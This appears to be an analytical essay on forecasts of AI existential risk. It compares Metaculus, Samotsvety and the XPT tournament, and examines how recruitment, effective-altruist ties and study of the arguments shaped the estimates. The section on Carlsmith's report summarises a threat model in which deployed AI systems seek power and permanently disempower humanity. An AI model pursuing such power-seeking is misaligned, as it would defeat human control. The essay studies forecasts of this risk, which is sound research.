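|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | – | 35% (368) | 65% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% (226) |
| About December 2024 | – | – | 57% (230) |
| By March 2025 | – | 30% (384) | 45% (241) |
| August 2025 | 35% (398) | – | 22% |
| October 2025 | 33% (413) | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | 25% (468) | 30% (329) |

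Multiplying the figures in the October 2024 row gives an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 7.5% chance of near-extinction by AI. The latest figures give about 8% and 2.5%. Estimated near-extinction risk fell by two thirds in under two years, mostly because forecasters came to think an AI catastrophe less likely to kill nearly everyone. These estimates are rough because multiplying medians ignores any overlap between the forecasters who think a catastrophe likely and those who expect AI to cause it.

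The site's most popular question on the subject moved much less. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. The community prediction was 1% in January 2025, with 1,285 forecasters and quartiles of 0.1% and 8%, and still 1% in October, with about 1,800 forecasters. That is compatible with a 2.5% chance of near-extinction by AI alone, because near-extinction would leave many survivors. On a related question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. Multiplying 2.5% by 22% gives about 0.5%, which is below the 1% for all causes.

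### Whether worried people dominate the answers

AI makes up 25% of the catastrophe risk in the latest Metaculus community prediction, close to its share of about 24% among the XPT superforecasters, who gave 9.05% for a catastrophe of any kind. If people worried about AI dominated the Metaculus questions, we should expect its share there to be unusually large. The Metaculus estimate for AI catastrophe is about four times the superforecasters' because Metaculus users think catastrophes in general are more likely. The forecasts were made three or four years apart, and AI's share on Metaculus was higher in 2024, at 37%. Still, worry about AI in particular can't easily explain why Metaculus users give a one in three chance that a tenth of humanity will die within a five-year period.

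The older track-record-weighted figures are similar in this respect. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) lists a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.21% for biotechnology and 1.87% for nuclear war. The listed risks add up to 9.7%, close to the superforecasters' total. AI stood out mainly for its severity. The chance of near-extinction from AI was about half the chance of an AI catastrophe, while the same ratio was about 3% for biotechnology and nuclear war. People worried about AI would probably say it is unusually likely to kill everyone, but so might anyone who thinks a hostile AI would pursue survivors and a virus wouldn't.

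A smaller question gives a better idea of how many forecasters are very worried. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, 70 people's forecasts had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high estimates. If the worried forecasters all said 50% and everyone else said 1%, the worried would be a quarter of the group. They don't dominate this question, but a quarter may be far more than their share of forecasters in general. If they were ten times as likely to answer as others, they would make up only about 3% of everyone who could have answered.

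The fall since 2024 may be a sign of selection in the earlier figures. In October 2024, the Metaculus median for the chance that an AI catastrophe would be nearly total was 68%. A few months later it was 45%, though only 15 more people had answered. If nobody else updated, those 15 held about 40% of the total weight, which was enough to lower the median that far. By June 2026, Metaculus showed 329 forecasters, but the latest 103 forecasts held about 96% of the weight. All 103 came after October 2024, so the October 2024 and June 2026 medians are close to being medians of two different groups.

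Perhaps the early forecasters were unusually worried and the later ones were more typical of the site. The influx of contest entrants in February 2025 would fit this, although the decline had begun by about December 2024. But the early forecasters may also have changed their minds. Some of them might now expect AI to cause smaller disasters, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, which would lower their estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe is nearly total without making them less worried overall. Metaculus could check its records to see whether the people who had answered by October 2024 later lowered their estimates or whether newcomers gave lower ones.

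## How the Samotsvety team was recruited, and its estimates without effective altruists

People join Samotsvety by invitation, so its founders' choices and friendships could affect its forecasts as much as the opinions of those who accept. The team published two versions of its 2022 estimates, one from all eleven forecasters and one from the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism (EA) before joining. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the team's ties to EA raised its estimates.

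### How the founders found their recruits

The three founders, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, won INFER's team competition in 2020 and 2021. When they invited others, they looked for sensible comments as well as strong records. Most recruits came from Good Judgment Open, a site where anyone can enter forecasting contests, and a few came from INFER and Metaculus.

Recruiting by score shouldn't favour people who fear AI. Samotsvety (2023) noted in an update on AI timelines that its members earned their records mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. Recruiting by the quality of comments depends more on the founders' tastes, since people tend to find a comment sensible when they agree with it. But the founders could learn little about someone's view of AI from a good comment about an election.

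The eleven people who made Samotsvety's AI forecasts had varied backgrounds. According to the team's *Team achievements*, they included a data scientist, an epidemiology student, an MBA student and someone who works in finance. Eight have listed scores from Good Judgment Open, with Brier scores 21% to 37% better than the median forecaster's. Four are listed as superforecasters. One of the eleven, Molly Hickman, also did some of the data analysis behind Hadshar's write-up of the XPT.

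Some strong forecasters joined through social connections instead. Lifland says this left the team "a bit more EA-skewed" than it would otherwise have been, which may be an understatement. Six of the eleven members had been highly engaged in EA before joining. If one in 20 of the strong forecasters available to the founders was that engaged, which is a guess, highly engaged effective altruists were about 23 times as likely as other forecasters to end up on the team. Even at one in five, they would have been about five times as likely. If all three founders were among the six, only three of the eight recruits were highly engaged, and the one-in-20 guess gives a ratio of about 11 for recruits.

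Members also chose whether to take part in the AI exercises. Samotsvety warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have self-selected into its January 2023 discussion, and added that nearly the same people had taken part in 2022. One of the eleven, the machine-learning student Alex Lyzhov, mainly joins forecasts about AI because of expertise in the field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, describes Samotsvety's members as "selected for interest in AI" compared with superforecasters. That description fits the decision to join the AI exercises better than recruitment to the team, because Samotsvety recruited members mostly on their general forecasting records.

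Effective altruists also prompted the forecasts. Lifland had mentioned in a book review that almost all his teammates gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded an EA research group, then asked for the team's numbers. The FTX Foundation, then a large funder of EA projects, separately asked for three more forecasts. A team known to think the risk negligible might have received fewer requests and never published its low numbers.

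### The discussions of Carlsmith's report

Joe Carlsmith's report divides the path to an existential catastrophe into six steps. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically and outperform people at tasks that bring power. People have strong incentives to build them. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers all of humanity. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The reader estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the six probabilities.

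Lifland extended the deadline to 2100 and gave the steps 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 35%. Modest disagreements about each step produce large differences in the final estimate. Someone who gave every step 60% would get about 5%. The team's lowest and highest estimates for takeover, 3% and 91.5%, correspond to average step probabilities of about 56% and 98.5%.

The forecasters discussed the report section by section in their weekly meetings. Most had read it, though Samotsvety says that those short of time may have only skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for instance, had researched how to make AI systems robust to hostile inputs, and had worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

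Lifland expected "tons of skepticism" from the group and was surprised by how little he found. His surprise is evidence that he hadn't knowingly recruited people who were worried about AI. The team published no estimates from before the discussions, so his surprise doesn't show that the report persuaded them. He described estimates of at least 5% from almost everyone and at least 10% from many. Carlsmith's original estimate was 5%, and some members may have anchored on it.

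Forecasters in the group's meetings also hear one another's numbers. The journalist Dylan Matthews sat in on a Saturday meeting for a Vox profile, excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future*. The members' estimates of the chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030 ranged from 8% to 24%. Matthews had come up with 5%, which felt "embarrassingly low" to him next to theirs. A new recruit might feel the same about a low estimate of AI risk. However, Lifland collected the published AI forecasts by survey, and the answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so any pressure to agree was clearly not irresistible.

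### Estimates with and without effective altruists

Lifland calculated the second set of estimates to reduce concerns about in-group bias. Most of the five had hardly engaged with EA before joining, and one shared its outlook but wasn't involved in the community. The table gives his results for all five questions. The last column, which isn't from Samotsvety, shows what the other six forecasters must have averaged if each published figure is a plain geometric mean of odds.

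| Question | All 11 | Range of the 11 | The 5 not highly engaged in EA | The other 6 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% | 53% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% | 76% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% | 38% |
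| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% | 69% |

The five were less worried than the other six, even though they thought transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was more likely to arrive by 2100. Dividing the chance of takeover by the chance of transformative AI gives about 16% for the five and 50% for the other six. These figures are rough because the two questions use slightly different definitions of advanced AI. The five did expect AGI to take longer, which could explain a little of their optimism, since it would leave more time to make AGI safe.

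The drop from 25% to 14% roughly halves the odds. In log-odds, it covers about 26% of the distance from 25% to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe, and about 16% of the distance to their 0.38% for AI extinction. On the conditional question, the drop from 38% to 23% covers about 18% of the distance to the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction if AGI arrived by 2070.

On these figures, most of the gap remains after the effective altruists are removed. The remaining five forecasters' estimate for takeover still implies odds more than seven times as high as those implied by the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe.

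### Trimming and chance

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts "in each case" before averaging, and the 38% for the other six is not adjusted for this. If he also did this for the smaller group, its 14% is the average of only three forecasts.

He also published the highest and lowest forecasts, so we can check how much trimming could matter. Restoring the 3% and the 91.5% raises the whole team's estimate for takeover only from 25% to 27%, but it could greatly change the comparison between the five and the other six. Suppose the person who said 91.5% was one of the five, and the other four all said 14%. Without trimming, both groups would average 27%. If instead one of the five said 3%, the other four said 14%, and the person at 91.5% was among the six, the five would average 10% and the six 49%. The published figures are compatible with both cases, though either would be a bit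 of a coincidence.

Even without trimming, chance could easily produce a difference this large. A range of 3% to 91.5% among eleven people suggests a standard deviation of about 1.8 in log-odds, if their forecasts roughly follow a bell curve. The group of five and the group of six differ by 1.3 in log-odds. If earlier involvement in EA were unrelated to the forecasts, groups of these sizes would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A 95% interval around the 26% share runs from below zero, which would mean that effective altruists lowered the team's estimate, to about 77%.

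### Reasons the share could be too low or too high

Small samples can mislead in either direction, but some features of the comparison make it understate the effect of selection. Most importantly, the five were also selected. The founders invited them, and they agreed to spend several meetings on AI risk and then answer questions about it. People can worry about AI without any connection to EA, so the five may have been more worried than other strong forecasters when they joined. If so, selection had already inflated their 14%, and the calculation misses that part of the effect.

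Influence within the team could also hide some of the selection. The five read the same report as their teammates and discussed it with them, and several became more involved in EA after joining. Suppose they arrived at 7% and the discussions raised them to 14%, while the other six stayed at 38%. The team's average would have been 19% when its members joined, and removing the effective altruists would have closed 48% of the gap with the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe, nearly double the share calculated from the published figures.

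But influence could also make the calculation overstate selection. If the discussions raised the effective altruists' estimates more than the others', the two groups would have differed less when they joined. The effective altruists might have found the report easier to accept because they already knew the arguments, or felt more pressure to agree with friends who worked on AI risk. Without estimates from before the discussions, one can't tell whether influence widened or narrowed the difference.

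The calculation also overstates selection on belief if the six were more worried for other reasons that tend to go with EA. They may have had more AI expertise than their teammates, or read more about the subject before they joined. The team would still have ended up with more worried people than a random group of strong forecasters, but the difference due to expertise or reading would not be selection on belief.

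An ordinary group of strong forecasters would include a few effective altruists, so removing all of them also overcorrects if the aim is to imitate such a group. If a tenth of the group gave the average estimate of the six, 38%, and the rest gave that of the five, 14%, the combined estimate would be about 16%, and the share covered would fall from 26% to 21%.

The total distance is uncertain because Samotsvety forecast AI takeover, while the XPT superforecasters forecast deaths. If the superforecasters would have given 5% for takeover, because they thought AI might take control without killing many people, the move from 25% to 14% would cover 39% of the distance. If they would have given only 1%, because they expected most AI catastrophes to come from accidents or misuse, it would cover 20%.

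Invitation by the founders seems the most serious of these problems because it affects all five forecasters. The 26% is therefore better read as a rough estimate of the effect of selection through EA than of selection as a whole. Even that estimate comes from so few people that the true effect of selection through EA could be much larger or zero.

### Later estimates and other groups

Samotsvety has not repeated the comparison in its later forecasts. In January 2023, Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked the team to update its timelines, and eight members submitted forecasts. On average they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human expert. In September 2022, the team had given a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 under a different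 definition.

Samotsvety attributed the change to the members' experience with recent AI systems and to more time spent thinking, including about how much to worry about selection in the arguments they hear. The update doesn't give an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so readers can't tell from it whether expecting AGI sooner made the team more worried.

A newer estimate, Samotsvety (2024), gave a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade. The six individual forecasts were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. This estimate can't be compared directly with the 25% for takeover. A million deaths is a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity, but the deadline was only ten years away. The forecasters also counted some events in several categories, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count as an AI disaster,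 a biological disaster and a war.

The highest forecast in the group was 40%, and the forecaster who gave it explained how such a high number could come from fairly ordinary disasters. This person saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths in one year, including deaths in wars that used AI, at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it, which comes to 40% overall. Another forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

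In the 2024 exercise, the seven contributors gave 23% for a war causing a million deaths in a year and 22% for a natural pandemic, both more than double their figure for AI. Only four of the seven had been among the eleven in 2022, so the lower estimate for AI in 2024 doesn't show whether the original members changed their minds. Samotsvety did not report how many of the contributors had earlier ties to EA.

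No other forecasting team appears to have published AI risk estimates broken down by members' earlier involvement in EA, but some surveys of AI experts compare people by their knowledge of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In one set of results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave 9% and those who had thought little gave 5%. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.9, compared with about 3.7 between the six and the five Samotsvety forecasters. Like the Samotsvety result, neither survey shows whether knowledge led to worry or the reverse.

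In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the organisers recruited the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and the wider EA community. But they chose them for their opinions, so the project can't show how much ties to EA matter among forecasters in general.

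## Who joined and who declined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT's organisers recruited much more widely than Samotsvety's founders did, but participants still had to volunteer for months of work on how humanity might end. This self-selection could have raised the experts' estimates, lowered the superforecasters', or both.

### How the organisers found participants

The organisers wrote personally to many superforecasters and posted on a forum where superforecasters discuss which projects to join. To find experts, they contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Independent analysts rated the applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and the organisers offered places to those rated highest.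 Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear war and 9 in climate change, while 15 studied long-run risks in general.

The organisers also advertised on the EA Forum, with an endorsement from the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. They asked for people who had studied existential risk, even informally, and who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The pay was $2,000 to $10,000. That is at least $40 an hour for someone who worked only the minimum hours, which would attract a graduate student more than a researcher at a large AI company.

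In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, called the experts a "convenience sample". He said they had closer ties to EA, and were perhaps younger, than most people would expect of experts. He would have preferred to sample from a well-defined list of about 2,000 people.

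The application form included questions about existential risk, so the organisers could compare the applicants they accepted with those they turned down. They don't appear to have published the comparison. It would show whether their screening favoured worried people, but not whether worried people were more likely to apply.

About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger doubts that this affected the final medians much, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds. That is reasonable if those who left and those who stayed started with similar estimates, which the organisers could check from the first round of forecasts.

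The dropout rates may also be a clue to what sort of expert joined. Long forecasting tournaments are familiar to superforecasters but an unusual commitment for experts with full-time jobs. Experts willing to join one may be especially open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. If so, the tournament's experts would be more worried than their colleagues who stayed away. But many of the experts who dropped out may simply have been busy.

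### Effective altruists among the experts

According to the organisers' full report on the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said in a survey that they had attended an EA meetup. If everyone answered, that is about 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. The organisers don't seem to have published the share among the 32 AI experts, or separate risk estimates for people who had and hadn't attended.

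Even without that breakdown, an extreme case shows how much the attendees could matter. If 42% of the AI experts had attended and all of them gave estimates above the experts' median, the non-attendees above the median would make up only 8% of the group. Non-attendees are 58% of the group, so about 14% of them would be above the median. The experts' median would then be at the 86th percentile of the non-attendees' estimates.

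The table shows this case and some milder ones. The last two columns also require assuming that the non-attendees' forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 in log-odds, the spread that Samotsvety's range suggested for its members. The gap is the difference in log-odds between the AI experts' 3% for AI extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

| Attendees above the experts' median | Position of that median among non-attendees | Non-attendees' own median | Share of the gap closed |
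|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th percentile | 3% | 0% |
| 67% | 62nd percentile | 1.7% | 26% |
| 75% | 68th percentile | 1.3% | 40% |
| 100% | 86th percentile | 0.4% | 94% |

In the most extreme case, the attendees account for nearly the whole gap. The case in the second row is more plausible. The Samotsvety forecasters who had been highly engaged in EA gave odds of takeover about 3.7 times those of their teammates. If the XPT's attendees differed from the other experts by the same factor, about two thirds of them would be above the median, and removing them would close about a quarter of the gap. Even that may be an overestimate, since going to one meetup is a much weaker tie to EA than being highly engaged.

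The superforecasters' median depends far less on effective altruists. Even if all the attendees among the superforecasters were above the median, removing them would lower the median only from 0.38% to about 0.3%.

Surveys of AI researchers also count against a large effect. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with the XPT experts' 3% for extinction alone. If EA ties had raised the XPT experts' median from 0.4% to 3%, we would expect researchers in general to give estimates much lower than 5%. The two results aren't fully independent, because the tournament's background material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The experts may have anchored on these, although the superforecasters had the same list and gave a median of 0.38%.

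A breakdown by attendance would be easy to misread, because people who attended a meetup probably also knew more about the subject. About 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Nearly the same shares had attended a meetup, so many of the same people may be in both groups. If attendees turned out to be more worried, they would still need to be compared with non-attendees who had worked on the subject just as long.

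### People who declined

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. The three expected the questions to be dull and preferred to read or do crossword puzzles. This selection on belief makes the superforecasters who joined look more worried than superforecasters in general.

Three refusals make almost no difference to the median of 89 forecasts. Had those three people joined and given very low estimates, the median would have moved from the 45th-lowest forecast to a point between the 43rd and 44th. But for each person who explained a refusal, several others may have ignored the invitation for the same reason. If the superforecasters' estimates were spread out as in the table above, adding about 27 absentees who dismissed the risk would halve the odds implied by the group's median.

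Karger also suggested that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them, but he gave no examples. The tournament did attract people with such work to do, since 44% of the experts who took part had worked more than 200 hours on existential risk in the past year, although 200 hours is only five weeks of a full-time job. Karger wasn't very concerned about these absences, because the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys. Busy, worried people may have skipped those surveys too, though they had less reason to, since a survey takes far less time than a four-month tournament.

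If Karger is right about both groups, the real gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than the one the tournament measured. The superforecasters' median would have been lower if those who dismissed the risk and declined to join had taken part, and the experts' median would have been higher if their most worried colleagues had.

### Doubts about the participants' qualifications

Some participants later questioned whether the organisers had applied their own labels strictly. One believed they did not deserve to be counted as a superforecaster, and described a teammate who thought humans could not go extinct unless God decided it. Another, who had found the tournament through a blog, was neither an academic nor a superforecaster and withdrew early. Others recalled careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

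These anecdotes are hard to interpret because participants didn't always know which group they were in. The public advertisements were meant to attract experts, and the superforecasters came mainly through personal messages and their own forum. Someone who applied after reading a blog may well have been in the expert group. If so, the complaint is about how the organisers chose experts.

If some ordinary forecasters were among the superforecasters, they probably raised that group's median. The organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer questionnaires. The public's median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, about five times the superforecasters'. Replacing a few true superforecasters with people like these would have narrowed the gap with the experts.

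Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters most worried about AI, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and guessed that a respectable publication on one of the risks was enough to qualify as an expert. A participant sceptical of AI risk thought most of those worried about it understood machine learning only superficially. But McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and the organisers say their experts included well-published researchers from leading AI labs.

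McCluskey's impression matters because few people would spend years studying how AI could cause a catastrophe if they thought the chance was negligible, whereas someone may join an AI lab out of enthusiasm for the technology. The larger the share of the tournament's AI experts who came from risk research, the more we should expect selection on belief to have raised their median forecast.

### Pessimists becoming experts and forecasters leaving

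Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighed the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics. The answer depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts of extinction. He put the chance that the superforecasters, rather than the experts, were right at about three in four.

Part of his case is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are especially likely to want to learn about them and so become experts. He can't see why people who are too optimistic would be especially likely to enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. He adds that tournaments correct forecasters who are too optimistic in general, while experts may never get such feedback on their pessimism.

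The claim about experts is plausible, although Clancy offers no data for it. It applies better to the 15 people who studied long-run risks in general than to the AI researchers from industry. Evidence of selection also doesn't show that the experts are wrong.

His claim about forecasters is incomplete, because tournaments can favour people who expect little change even if people don't enter them out of optimism. The questions that earned superforecasters their title mostly resolved within a year or so, and the world usually changes little in that time. Someone who habitually bets against dramatic change will tend to do well on such questions, and might carry the habit over to questions about 2100, where it may be a mistake.

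Feedback from short-run questions can't do much to correct that habit. If an event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.01% will both nearly always see it fail to happen. The feedback also didn't give superforecasters a clear lead on the tournament's own short-run questions. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

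In a 2023 discussion of the tournament's results, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that selection could lower the superforecasters' estimates. He accepted that people may become AI safety researchers because they think the risk is high, but added that forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have left general forecasting for AI safety work. Those who remained would then be less worried than good forecasters in general, even if nobody had joined out of optimism.

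Miller's explanation would account for the gap only if a great many superforecasters had left. If ten worried people had left an original pool of 99, and estimates were spread out as assumed earlier, bringing them back would raise the median from 0.38% to only about 0.5%. Raising it to the AI experts' 3% would require about 67 worried people to have left an original pool of 156. It is hard to believe that over 40% of superforecasters gave up general forecasting because of AI.

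Superforecasters also keep the title if they take jobs working on these risks, and about ten of those in the tournament had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year. Some who moved into AI safety may have been too busy to take part, or may have joined as experts instead, but there were probably too few of them to change the median much.

Others in the same discussion accused AI safety researchers of exaggerating the danger because their jobs depend on it. That would be an influence on researchers after they joined the field, rather than selection. Miller replied that anyone who wanted money or fame would choose a different career. AI companies have a financial reason to downplay the danger. Some of the tournament's AI experts worked in industry, so incentives may have pushed different experts in opposite directions.

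### Disagreement about other risks

The tournament covered several dangers besides AI, which helps to test whether the gap between experts and superforecasters arose because the worried participants came from communities preoccupied with AI. If it did, the two groups should disagree much more about AI than about other threats. The table compares their median forecasts for events by 2100. For the pathogens, the event is the death of more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

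| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Deaths from an engineered pathogen | 10.25% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Deaths from a pathogen nobody engineered | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.4 |

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about AI extinction. They seem to have disagreed even more about extinction from engineered diseases. Clancy converted the forecasts into a yearly risk for the period after such diseases become possible, and found that the experts' figure was 143 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' yearly risk was less than two in a million, so a small absolute change in it would greatly change the ratio. There were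 also only 12 nuclear and 12 biological specialists, so one or two unusual people could have shifted either group's median. Still, the disagreement about AI doesn't stand out from the others, as it should if its cause were specific to AI.

Effective altruism (EA) could still be part of the explanation, because many of its members also worry about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the organisers recruited experts on all these subjects partly through the same networks. If the nuclear and biological specialists who had attended EA meetups gave much higher estimates than their colleagues, selection through EA could explain several of the gaps. Otherwise, the nuclear gap would need another explanation, which might also apply to AI.

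Astral Codex Ten concludes instead that the groups agreed wherever there was good evidence from the past and disagreed about events that had never happened. The forecasts for natural extinction fit this explanation well. Those for natural pandemics fit it less well, even though centuries of records are available. Both groups may have read those records reasonably, but the experts gave odds 2.4 times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for engineered pathogens.

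The share of the AI gap that reflects a general difference in outlook depends on which other risk is used for comparison. If the experts' pessimism about nuclear war is typical of how they think about any danger, general pessimism accounts for about 94% of the AI gap in log-odds. The share is 41% if natural pandemics are used instead, and zero if natural extinction is used. Natural extinction may be a poor comparison, because both groups could look up published estimates of how often large asteroids hit or supervolcanoes erupt.

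Individual forecasts give better evidence of a general outlook, because the participants most worried about AI also gave higher probabilities to natural disasters, which reading about AI shouldn't affect. The organisers divided participants into thirds by how worried they were about AI. Clancy notes that the most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third.

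Clancy takes this as a sign that the experts are biased towards pessimism. The comparison, though, is between people who are more and less worried about AI, not between experts and superforecasters, and those two groups gave the same median for natural extinction. It shows that some people are gloomier than others about almost everything, but not that the gloomier people are wrong or that the expert group would have been less worried about AI with fewer of them.

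In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested a more charitable reading, that participants who think civilisation is fragile will expect more deaths from any large shock, whether from a volcano or from AI. Some risks are also connected, since advances in AI could make it easier to design a pathogen or destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Of these two explanations, only a belief in fragility can account for the answers about asteroids.

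Some people may also give larger numbers than others when they mean "very unlikely". When the organisers showed the public the known probabilities of several rare events, such as being killed by lightning, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million. Part of this drop was surely anchoring, because several people in a follow-up survey chose the lowest number on offer. But a person who rarely uses probabilities below 0.1% will give high estimates for every remote danger, whatever they think of AI. The organisers had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters by the time of Karger's 2024 interview, so it isn't clear how much this habit contributed to the gap.

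Karger and colleagues also report that the participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. We should expect this if they mostly talked to other worried people before the tournament. It could also happen because people commonly assume that others share their opinions, which would affect worried people even if they had reached their views alone.

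## Whether forecasters were worried before they studied AI risk

Forecasters who give high estimates of AI catastrophe have usually read more about it than those who give low estimates. If the reading made them worried, skilled forecasters who study the same material should raise their estimates. If they read about AI because they were already worried, sceptics who study the material should keep roughly the same estimates.

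A clean test of whether studying AI risk changes people's estimates would record those estimates before they had read anything about it, assign the reading at random and give them months to absorb it. No published study appears to have done all three. Most of the evidence comes from people who already had an opinion, which may make the effect of studying the subject look smaller than it is, because people who have already rejected an argument are unlikely to accept it when they hear it again.

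### Changes during the XPT

The superforecasters in the XPT spent four months in contact with people who feared AI, and didn't become more worried. Between the first and last rounds, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap in log-odds shrank by about 18%, entirely because the experts' median fell. Some of that drop may be due to dropout, because the median of around 30 people's estimates can change a lot when a few leave.

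Critics replied that the superforecasters had hardly studied the subject. Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could take in the arguments in a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions. One superforecaster's team seems to have barely argued, and another participant, Damien Laird, noticed comments and messages dwindling over the months. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project partly to answer these complaints.

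### Two months of argument between sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project ran through April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

The organisers chose both groups for their beliefs. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The eleven concerned participants, found through Open Philanthropy and the EA community, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%. Several also had strong public forecasting records.

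The sceptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that the organisation's staff recommended. Most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum.

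All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
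| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Number who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Number who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

One more sceptic changed their number only to correct a typing mistake.

Eighty hours of study didn't make the sceptics as a group more worried. The rise in their median closed about 3% of the original gap in log-odds, and their mean fell. The largest relative change was one person's move from one in 100 million to one in a million. Without that person and the typing mistake, the geometric mean of the sceptics' odds fell by about a tenth.

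Studying AI risk did affect some forecasters. One raised their estimate of the risk from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior, which might lead to conflict. Another doubled their estimate to 0.2%, partly because they had learned how worried some AI developers were. Others became less worried, for example because they expected regulation to slow the technology down.

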